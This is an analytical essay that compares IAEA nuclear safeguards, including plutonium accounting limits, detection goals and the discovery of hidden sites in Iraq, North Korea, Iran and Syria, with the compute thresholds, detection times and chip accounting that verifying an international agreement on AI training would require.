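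Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant shows how large the mismatch can become. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) puts its potential output at up to 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and WISE International, another anti-nuclear group, puts it at about nine tonnes at full capacity. Both figures describe the plant's design, and by 2013 technical and financial problems had delayed its start 19 times.

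With the lower figure, a single annual balance works out as follows:

1. An error of 1% on 8,000 kg is 80 kg. Statisticians treat this as one standard deviation, so in a typical year the books of a perfectly honest operator would be out by something like that amount.
2. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors must ignore any apparent loss smaller than 1.65 standard deviations, or about 132 kg.
3. To be 95% sure of catching a real theft, they need it to exceed that threshold by another 1.65 standard deviations. The smallest theft that they can reliably detect is then about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

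Using the IAEA's own probabilities does not change the result much. For a 90% chance of detection, the loss must reach 234 kg if the false-alarm rate is 5%, or 289 kg if it is 1%. At the 5% rate, a thief who took exactly one significant quantity would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for an operator who took nothing.

Accounting can work at smaller plants. *Data*, from the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese campaign group, records that an older plant at Tokai separated 259 kg of plutonium in 2004. The same calculation gives a detectable loss of 8.5 kg there, about one significant quantity. A plant that separates more than roughly 240 kg a year cannot meet the IAEA's goal using an annual balance with a 1% error. Rokkasho would need an error of about 0.03%, roughly one-thirtieth of the 1% standard.

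Greenpeace claimed only that inspectors would miss "tens of kilograms" a year, several times less than 263 kg. Both figures could be right, since a modern plant may measure plutonium more accurately than the 1970s standard, and operators can calculate the plutonium balance more often. If they do so every month, the error on one month's plutonium is about 7 kg, and inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg. Slow theft is harder to detect. If each month's errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the detectable loss over a year falls to about 76 kg. But if the errors come from one badly calibrated instrument, they add up, and the detectable loss is 263 kg again.

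A state can hide a theft of plutonium within this uncertainty without falsifying its records. It reports the loss accurately as material unaccounted for and relies on inspectors to attribute it to instrument error.

The IAEA has known about the problem for decades. According to the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), the large Barnwell plant, built by the late 1970s, already "challenged the ability to meet IAEA detection goals". Carlson and colleagues write that groups of states later worked with the agency on guidelines for reprocessing plants so large that accounting could not detect the loss of one significant quantity in a year.

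Other measures have to fill the gap. Inspectors check that the plant's layout matches the declared design, with no hidden pipe leading out. They install cameras, seals and instruments that run unattended, and at plants that handle a lot of plutonium they may be present continuously. Japan's government also points to surveillance and seals when it answers its critics. These measures are meant to detect plutonium as someone removes it, which doesn't require knowing the total to within 8 kg. Relying on them reverses the order of importance in the IAEA's model agreement, which makes accounting the fundamental measure and surveillance a complement. The IAEA's 90% was a target for accounting and sampling, and it does not measure how well cameras and seals protect a plant like Rokkasho.

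### Whether the figures are too lenient

The 2022 glossary has the same amounts and conversion times as the 2001 edition, and critics think both are out of date. Baker reports the view that a bomb could need between an eighth and half of the material the IAEA assumes, or 1 to 4 kg of plutonium. Carlson and colleagues also mention experts who believe modern weapons need less than older designs, and suggest that the IAEA could lower the figure or let it vary.

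The IAEA's definition supports the critics. If a competent designer could make a bomb with 4 kg, the IAEA cannot rule out a bomb made from that amount, so 8 kg is too high under its own definition. A state making its first weapon might well need more than an experienced one, but the definition is based on what is possible rather than what is likely.

A lower figure would require much more inspection. In the store of 1,000 containers, the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of detection would rise from 251 to 438 at 4 kg, 684 at 2 kg and 900 at 1 kg. The largest plants would miss the goal by an even wider margin. At 4 kg, an annual balance could meet the goal only at plants that separate less than about 120 kg of plutonium a year.

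The criticism of the time goals is strongest for low enriched uranium, which inspectors may leave unchecked for a year. Critics cited by Baker argue that modern centrifuges enrich uranium significantly faster than the equipment in use when the IAEA set the goals. A rough calculation supports them. Enriching enough 4% reactor fuel to weapons grade for one bomb takes on the order of 1,000 separative work units, the standard measure of a plant's output. A commercial plant that produces a million units a year does that much work in about nine hours. Its operator would first have to rearrange the centrifuges and later turn the product into metal, but the whole process could still take far less than a year.

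At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, the IAEA uses short-notice inspections rather than relying on annual visits. Its inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls, measure radiation and take samples to look for uranium enriched beyond the declared level.

The IAEA's time goals are also meant for governments. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that warning time means little when the thief is a terrorist group, because the group does not respond to political pressure and may evade capture for a long time.

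### From single plants to whole states

Until the 1990s the IAEA set its goals for one plant at a time. Its Safeguards Criteria, developed between 1988 and 1995, specified how often inspectors should visit each type of facility and how much they should measure. The IAEA treated a given type of reactor the same way in every state because it assumed that any state might have a hidden plant where it could process diverted material for a weapon. Carlson and colleagues consider this system transparent and impartial, but they accept the criticism that it was inflexible and sometimes led to over-inspection.

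The discovery of Iraq's secret weapon programme in 1991 showed the weakness of concentrating on declared sites, and the IAEA then began to assess each state as a whole. Many states agreed to an Additional Protocol, which requires them to report more and lets inspectors visit more places.

An assessment now starts from the ways a particular state could obtain one significant quantity of weapon-usable material. The IAEA calls each way an acquisition path. In one such path, the state diverts spent fuel from a declared store, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared facility, and turns it into metal at an undeclared site. Analysts consider which paths are technically plausible for that state, without judging whether its government wants a bomb. They then choose inspections to cover the steps and set a target for each, such as the probability of detecting the diversion of one significant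 quantity within a given period.

The significant quantity still marks the end of each path in this system, but the IAEA can now adjust the detection probability and the time limit from state to state. Baker gives the example of a state with no known reprocessing plant, which could not easily extract plutonium from its spent fuel. The IAEA may inspect that fuel less often and put the effort into enrichment plants instead.

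Inspectors' measurements are now only part of the evidence. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how evaluators, roughly once a year, compare each state's reports with what inspectors collect and with all other available information, including news, trade records and what other governments pass on. If a state has an Additional Protocol and the evaluators find no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It may then inspect some facilities less intensively. By the end of 2018, it had reached this conclusion for 42 of the 53 states without nuclear weapons that had both nuclear facilities and an Additional Protocol in force.

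The IAEA also tried relaxing the time goals for states in good standing, from three months to twelve for spent fuel and from one month to three for fresh fuel containing plutonium. It later dropped these fixed limits on the advice of its expert group, and now sets the frequency of inspections for each state. Carlson and colleagues propose basing that frequency on how long the state would need to complete its most important acquisition path.

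They also argue that the significant quantity does not apply to the search for undeclared activities. A state that secretly practises enrichment on a small amount of uranium has broken its agreement, even though it is far from having a bomb. Inspectors have no formula, like the one for containers, for how much searching gives a 90% chance of finding such work, because nobody knows how many places there are to search.

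The loss of fixed rules has worried some inspected states. In 2012 several of them complained that the IAEA had not described the state-level approach properly, and that it could lead to subjective or politically motivated conclusions. After further debate, the agency's General Conference resolved in 2014 that the IAEA must apply the approach strictly within existing agreements and consult each state about it. More than 100 groups now evaluate states, and Carlson and colleagues find too little public information to judge whether the groups' evaluations are consistent.

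The IAEA's annual report on safeguards used to include how far inspections had met their amount and time goals, as it did in 2000. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, complains that later reports have contained less and less of this technical information and more about finances (FDD 2017). It has become harder to find out how often inspectors meet the goal, though the 8 kg figure itself is public.

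## What the same detection goals would require of AI training

An AI agreement modelled on nuclear safeguards would need to specify how much compute inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Nobody has agreed on these figures, but researchers have proposed several limits on compute, and rough detection times and probabilities follow from those limits by simple arithmetic.

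### A significant quantity of compute

The IAEA could derive its figure of 8 kg of plutonium from the amount needed for a bomb. Limits on training compute can't be derived the same way, because nobody has yet made a model that gives its owner a decisive advantage, so the proposed limits are based on other considerations.

The strictest limits come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Scher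 and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. They chose a low limit because they consider setting it too high much worse than setting it too low. They also considered that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models not far behind the best of 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would start slightly below what developers were already doing.

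Baker and colleagues define their scope as thousands of chips running for several months, which covers frontier development without intruding on smaller users. Five thousand chips running for 90 days would do roughly 10^25 operations. Baker and colleagues treat as a separate question whether a rule such as "fewer than X operations" would prevent the harm that worries governments.

Existing laws set thresholds for a different purpose. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export-control rule since dropped. A European developer who passes the threshold takes on extra duties but may still train the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends this use, in which regulators use the threshold to identify models that may be risky, then test them before deciding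 what to do.

The available figures are a cautious guess, the size of a large industrial project, and a threshold for paperwork. None is an estimate of how much compute would let one state prevail over another.

A more direct approach is to ask how large a lead a particular violation would give. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the data needed to answer this. It combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year. Among models built with the same methods, each tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 points.

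If an agreement caps training runs at 10^24 operations and one state secretly uses 10^26, that state gains two tenfold steps, or 0.77 points. This is about 17 months of progress at the recent pace, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. The estimate is shaky because it depends on three families of Meta's Llama models, and the lead ranges from 12 to 20 months across them. It also doesn't settle whether a 17-month lead would be decisive, but it would give negotiators more to discuss than a round number.

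### How long a covert run takes

Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they cannot weigh operations. Chips perform operations over time, so a small cluster can do as much as a large one if it runs for longer. The calculation for a run of 10^26 operations goes as follows:

1. A modern AI chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume it achieves 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14.
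2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day.
3. Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives about 2.9 million chip-days.

*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) makes a similar calculation for two Nvidia chips. Its assumptions give about 1.4 million chip-days for the H100, running at lower precision, and about 6.2 million for the older A100. It then adds 50% for bugs and cluster failures.

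| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 operations | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

If inspectors assume full preparation, as the IAEA does, they assume that the developer has already written the code, prepared the data and finished the small test runs. Only the training itself remains, and the table shows how long it takes.

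Inspectors must return before the run ends, early enough for governments to act. The longest acceptable gap between checks is the length of the run minus the time needed to respond. If governments need 30 days, a run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips allows a gap of about 259 days, so annual inspections would be too rare. On 100,000 chips the run ends in 29 days, so no inspection schedule would give governments enough time. The IAEA's one-month goal for plutonium would also fail here, because a state that started the day after an inspection would have its model before the inspectors came back.

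A lower limit makes this worse, since a smaller run ends sooner. 10,000 chips would need three days to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues would continuously monitor all large groups of chips rather than rely on periodic visits, and would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, anywhere else. Sixteen of the chips in the example would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

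Catching a training run halfway is also less useful than catching a plutonium diversion halfway, because half of a training run leaves a usable model, while half of a bomb's plutonium is not enough for a bomb. On the scale that Ho and colleagues devised, halving the compute lowers a model's score by about 0.12 points, or two and a half months of recent progress. A tenth of the compute leaves a model only about eight months behind the one the state intended. A model from an interrupted run would do somewhat worse than this, because developers plan a run around its full length. Still, inspectors who want to deny a cheater most of the benefit have to find the run in its first days or weeks, so the gap between checks must be much shorter than the calculation above allows.

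After a training run ends, an agreement can only try to stop the use of the model. The owner can copy the model file and return the chips to lawful work, whereas stolen plutonium is still metal that a state could in principle give back and inspectors could weigh. Scher and colleagues want to halt training before anyone produces a dangerous model, because an agreement would otherwise also have to control inference (the running of finished models), which would be more invasive. They add that a model able to do AI research could find more efficient methods and so make up for a shortage of chips.

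As they acknowledge, their plan leaves the world's chips in place, so a state that openly abandoned the agreement might train a forbidden model quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

### The chance of noticing

The IAEA's sampling formula gives small sample sizes when applied to chips. If a state declares 20 million chips and uses 10,000 of them for a covert run, inspectors who pick about 4,600 chips at random have a 90% chance of picking at least one from the run. With plutonium, they had to check a quarter of the containers in a store because the state needed to falsify only eight. A covert run takes thousands of chips, so it is hard to keep all of them out of a sample.

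An inspector cannot tell by looking at a chip that is answering customers' questions today whether it worked on a covert training run last week. An emptied container, by contrast, stays empty until somebody refills it. Inspectors therefore need a record of what each chip did between visits, and the operator must not be able to alter that record.

Baker and colleagues describe devices that could supply one. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure signs of activity such as power use. Inspectors' own secure chips would then repeat samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. The inspectors would also add up all the declared work and compare it with what the data centre could have done. This is the AI version of the material balance at a nuclear plant:

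unexplained compute = (chips × speed × utilisation × time) − declared work

Utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice, is the uncertain term because it varies with the program, the network and the skill of the engineers. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 chips reports 40% utilisation but achieves 45%. The hidden five percentage points would be enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 231 days, even if every chip were accounted for and every declared job were genuine. A dishonest operator could blame the low reported figure on inefficient software, much as a dishonest operator of a plutonium plant could blame missing material on its instruments. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation a cluster can achieve among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

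Better auditing would narrow the gap. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job and disclose how much of their computing goes into making models more capable. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that with additional measures auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even against companies under strong pressure to evade the rules. For a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could do 10^26 operations in 48 days.

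All this applies only to chips that a state has declared, because a random sample cannot include chips missing from the list. A state that plans to cheat will choose whichever method inspectors cover less well. If inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing misuse at declared data centres and a 20% chance of finding a secret one, the state will use a secret one and face a 20% chance of detection.

### The same hidden cluster in a larger stock

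Suppose that 500,000 hidden chips are enough to alarm the other parties. At the speed assumed above, these chips could do 10^26 operations in about six days. To rule out a hidden stock of that size, inspectors must account for the world's AI chips to within 2.5% if there are 20 million, or 0.25% if there are 200 million. The 6% that Dean and Larsen hope for, which covers only declared computing, is too coarse in the first case and 24 times too coarse in the second.

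Large reprocessing plants such as Rokkasho pose the same problem for the IAEA, but a plant has a design capacity, while the stock of chips has been growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, reports in *Our latest work* that Broadcom shipped AI processors equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much computing power as in the previous quarter. That one supplier's quarterly shipments were four times the size of the hidden cluster in the example.

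Many of these chips are also used outside the best-known AI companies. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors who audited only those five would not see how the rest is used.

A search for existing chips can also miss a small percentage that amounts to a large number. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the designers of one proposed deal between the United States and China expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% would be 300,000 chips if there were 20 million in total, or 3 million if there were 200 million.

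Scher and colleagues insist on a fixed goal because they think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This makes sense for a treaty that bans large training runs everywhere, since a hidden cluster would have no lawful competitor. If everyone may keep training, a cheater with 500,000 hidden chips in a world of 200 million would be far behind the lawful leaders. Negotiators could then set the goal as a share of the stock, so verification would not have to become more precise as the stock grew. Such a goal would resemble Nitze's standard.

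### An amount that shrinks every year

While the IAEA's 8 kg stays fixed, the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls as researchers find better methods.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition program, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more recent rate of about threefold a year, and reports that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. The three estimates of this fall come from different tasks and methods, so they do not prove that progress has sped up.

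To reach their figure, Ho and colleagues first used the Llama models to measure how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. They then measured how much the best models had improved beyond what their extra compute explained, which was about 0.3 points a year. Matching that gain with compute alone would take about six times as many operations. The uncertainty is very large, and the three Llama families give rates from no improvement to 50-fold a year. When they looked only at the models that made the best use of their compute, the central estimate rose to ninefold. They also warn that the rate may differ between small and large runs, which they lacked the data to test.

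The table shows how a threefold or sixfold rate would change a limit that starts at 10^26 operations, and how many chips a state would need to finish the equivalent run in 100 days.

| Years from now | Operations at threefold a year | Chips | Operations at sixfold a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 28,900 | 10^26 | 28,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
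| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |

At the sixfold rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would need few enough to escape MIRI's ban in a little over two and a half years. At the threefold rate, this would take a little over four years. To keep detecting the training of equally capable models, inspectors must therefore look for ever smaller clusters or monitor nearly all clusters from the start.

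MIRI would restrict the research as well. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary consumer computers would otherwise eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. Progress can also be sudden. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required 7.2-fold, and a state might give little warning of another such invention. They would verify the restrictions through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews, since they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted runs use only approved methods. Nuclear safeguards include no comparable limits on research, because the IAEA's 8 kg figure stays meaningful without them.

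The limit may not need to fall each year if the danger is a cheater's lead over states that obey it. Better training methods help both sides, so a run 100 times larger than the limit gives about the same lead as before. The limit has to fall only if some capabilities are dangerous whatever rivals have, as MIRI believes about superintelligence. The first-bomb argument is mostly about the lead, so it gives less reason to lower the limit, unless the cheater also keeps its better methods secret.

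Domestic regulators who want to examine only frontier models will raise their compute thresholds over time, while inspectors who want to prevent a fixed capability will lower theirs. Epoch AI points out that a legal threshold must rise or it will cover a large number of models, and Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A treaty threshold based on domestic law would therefore move in the wrong direction.

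Recent disclosures suggest that the usual thresholds are too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, although McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other companies.

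On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the news "really bad" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He noted that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" models, and guessed that its strongest ones took more than 10^26 operations. If one of them took 3 × 10^26 and newer methods cut that to a third, matching it would still take 10^26. Nesov's figures are guesses, but he is right that the average Claude model is a poor guide to the compute needed for the most capable one.

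### Better models without a larger run

A limit on new training runs also misses improvements to models that already exist. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then teach it to write code or solve scientific problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers.

Kaplan's data, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), show how much this later stage can add. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 did almost equally well at predicting text, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The two companies measure text prediction on different data, and the index scores come from tests run under different conditions, so small gaps mean little.

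A state could therefore start from a lawful or downloaded model and do only the later stage in secret. The nuclear equivalent is a state that starts with highly enriched uranium, for which the IAEA sets a lower threshold. MIRI's draft treaty similarly limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations, a tenth of the limit for a new run.

Some researchers would prefer to limit what a model achieves. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. More efficient pretraining would not make such a limit obsolete, because loss measures the result rather than the compute used to reach it. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, and warns that a limit on pretraining alone could encourage developers to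 do more reinforcement learning, which might bring its own safety problems.

Developers could also manipulate the metric. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that it must be possible to build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would do badly at predicting ordinary text. They still think the proposal would be useful alongside other measures.

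A more basic problem with any limit of this kind is that inspectors cannot test a covertly trained model, because only the cheater has it. Tests can show whether a declared model complies, but inspectors looking for an undeclared one have to search for chips, electricity and people.

### Which IAEA tools carry over

Krawec looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA verification tools, for both model development and compute. She judged the counterparts by how complex they would be, whether they would need international cooperation, who would want them, and how soon they could start. She examined three in detail.

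She rates an open-source database as the most feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, trade announcements, scientific papers and social media posts about nuclear activity. It updates twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. An AI version could gather model releases, patents, research papers and shipping records for chips. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. It might give inspectors a reason to look at a particular site, but nobody could assign the database a detection probability.

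Some states voluntarily tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report more than once a year. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, and Krawec suggests adding incidents of misuse and the results of safety tests. But a state hiding a training run would leave it out of its reports.

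The tool closest to the 8 kg goal gets the lowest rating. Nuclear plants must give the IAEA an itemised list of all their material, which lets inspectors check whether any plutonium is missing. Krawec's equivalent is a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre, including chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling. She considers it sound in principle but unlikely soon, because no international body has the power to demand it. Even a complete inventory would cover only part of what inspectors need, because it would not show what the chips had computed.

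## Hidden sites, where safeguards failed and AI limits would be tested

An inventory lists only the buildings a state reports, just as the IAEA's detection goals apply only to material a state declares. Nobody has publicly shown that a state took a bomb's worth of material unnoticed from a plant under regular inspection. But Iraq, Iran and Syria all built undeclared plants that inspectors missed for years.

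### How five secrets came out

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They found the declared reactor fuel in order. But since the early 1980s Iraq had been working on several ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The work stayed secret until 1991, when Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council ordered it to open everything to inspection. A defector described large electromagnets for separating uranium isotopes. In June an inspection team photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired into the air.

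Four years later Iraq admitted that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had also begun a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel and make a single bomb within months. Inspectors had counted the fuel in November 1990 and found all of it. They were not due back for about six months, and the bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 stopped the work. So the system came close to failing at a declared site too, because inspectors came twice a year to check material that a state could convert in weeks or a few months. Baker concludes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons in spite of inspections, and that this persuaded governments to strengthen them greatly.

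North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declaration until 1992. It reported about 90 g of plutonium and said its technicians had separated it in one operation, in 1990. The IAEA tested this claim by chemically analyzing samples. Plutonium produces americium as it decays, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was last purified. The results pointed to operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite images then showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste, which might have let inspectors work out how much plutonium it had made. North Korea refused them access and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

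The IAEA detected the discrepancy in North Korea's plutonium within months of its first inspections, although it could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, so governments had 14 years of warning but did not prevent the test.

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed at a press conference in Washington that a large enrichment plant was under construction at Natanz. Inspectors first saw it the following February. Under the rules Iran then followed, a state had to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret was not clearly a breach. Iran did breach its obligations by failing to report uranium imports and experiments. The IAEA had already begun asking states to report a plant as soon as they decide to build it, and Iran agreed to this in 2003.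 Negotiators of an AI agreement would likewise have to choose whether states must declare a data centre when they plan it or when they switch it on.

The IAEA learned of Syria's hidden site only after Israel had destroyed it. Israeli aircraft bombed a building near the Euphrates, at Dair Alzour, on 6 September 2007. The United States waited until April 2008 to tell the agency that the building had held a nearly complete reactor suited to making plutonium. By the time inspectors arrived in June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building. The inspectors still found uranium particles that did not match anything Syria had declared, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

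Iran's second enrichment plant, Fordow, lies inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009. Three days later the United States, Britain and France gave the agency detailed evidence, and on 25 September their leaders made the site public at a summit in Pittsburgh. Their intelligence services had been watching it for years. Iran said it had started work in 2007, but satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make roughly one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium a year. Iran had not yet brought any uranium to the plant when inspectors visited in October.

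Only one of the five cases, North Korea's, began with the IAEA's own measurements. A lost war, an exile group and foreign intelligence services exposed the other four. This record gives little reason to think inspectors alone would have a 90% chance of finding a hidden site, although it can't provide a detection rate because nobody knows how many sites stayed hidden.

The discoveries also came too late to meet a one-month goal. By then, Syria had been building its reactor for about six years, and Iraq had worked on enrichment for about nine. But the hidden plants in Iraq, Iran and Syria were all found before they had made enough material for a bomb, because such plants take years to build and run. A covert training run takes weeks or months once the chips are in place. To have a similar margin, the other parties to an AI agreement would have to find the data centre during construction, or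 notice that the chips had gone missing.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can sign in addition to its ordinary safeguards agreement. The state must then report much more, including uranium mines, enrichment research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors may enter any building on a declared nuclear site, with two hours' notice if they are already there, and they normally give 24 hours' notice for other places. They may also take samples for traces of uranium and plutonium at any location, although a state that cannot grant access may offer somewhere nearby instead. With these rights, inspectors could have entered the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

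Before the protocol, the IAEA could already request a special inspection of a suspect site, but doing so was close to making an accusation, and North Korea refused such a request in 1993. Baker reports that inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often under the protocol because the political bar is much lower.

The protocol also prompted some states to reveal undeclared nuclear work. South Korea brought it into force in 2004 and within months disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 g of uranium with lasers four years earlier, far less than a significant quantity. A state that has to list its research and admit inspectors to its laboratories has a reason to report such work before inspectors find it.

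The protocol gives inspectors access, but they have to know where to go. According to Baker, the IAEA depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites that it lacks, and combines them with its own more limited information. In September 2018, for example, Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. Iran was applying the protocol at the time, and inspectors took samples there the next February. They found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain.

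Governments choose what intelligence to share, and when, to suit themselves. The United States and its allies kept quiet about Fordow for years, and Israel bombed the Syrian reactor without first telling the IAEA about it. Tips can also be false. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied partly on documents describing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger. The IAEA examined the documents and told the Security Council in March 2003 that they were forged. An agency that depends on tips therefore needs enough expertise to reject false ones.

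The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council without proving that it diverted nuclear material. Under paragraph 19 of the agency's 1972 model agreement, its board may do so if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The board reported North Korea on this basis in April 1993, although nobody had found the missing plutonium. If proof were required, a state could avoid being reported by refusing inspectors, but under paragraph 19 that refusal can lead to a report. The Security Council may still not act, as happened after the board reported Syria in June 2011.

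Baker found a clean record for safeguards with the Additional Protocol, but that record rests on at most a few known attempts at a serious violation, so it is weak evidence of a high detection rate. Suppose there were three attempts and inspectors detected all of them. A system that catches only 37% of cheaters would catch all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that a system catches at least 90% of cheaters, inspectors would need to detect 29 attempts in a row.

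The states under the protocol are not a random sample either, because a state that means to cheat has good reason not to sign. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but North Korea had no such agreement, Syria had none when it built its reactor, and Iran applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021 without ever ratifying it. The protocol may also deter cheating, in which case the shortage of attempts is a success, but we cannot tell from the record which explanation is right. The single-bomb standard has been tested in practice at declared sites but is still mostly an aim at hidden ones.

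### Declared chips and missing ones

For declared AI work, Baker and colleagues want inspectors to confirm that a model came from the training its developer describes and that it has the required properties, such as a low enough score on a test for dangerous abilities. To rule out undeclared work, inspectors must account for everything that known data centres do and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

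Technical devices help least with hidden data centres, because inspectors have to find a building before they can attach a network tap or a power sensor to its machines. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the amount and location of compute verifiable now or in the near future, but the methods it lists mostly start from known developers and operators. To find hidden ones, inspectors would need people who know about them. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, but call the effectiveness of all three unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well staff can lie. Governments may find it hard to check intelligence provided by another side. Satellite images and public information can supplement these methods, but Baker and colleagues consider them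 less robust.

AI inspectors' greatest advantage over nuclear inspectors would be the concentrated supply of chips. Many countries mine uranium, but, as Astral Codex Ten explains, only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries under their influence. Governments could audit the factories and allow them to ship only to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and customer records could help locate the rest. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

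Inspectors could therefore look for a hidden data centre by doing a sum:

missing chips = chips made − chips located − chips scrapped

If chip records are good enough, the chip balance can show that a hidden data centre might exist before anyone knows where it is. The IAEA cannot do this for uranium with the same confidence, because its records of what states mined and processed before safeguards began are poor.

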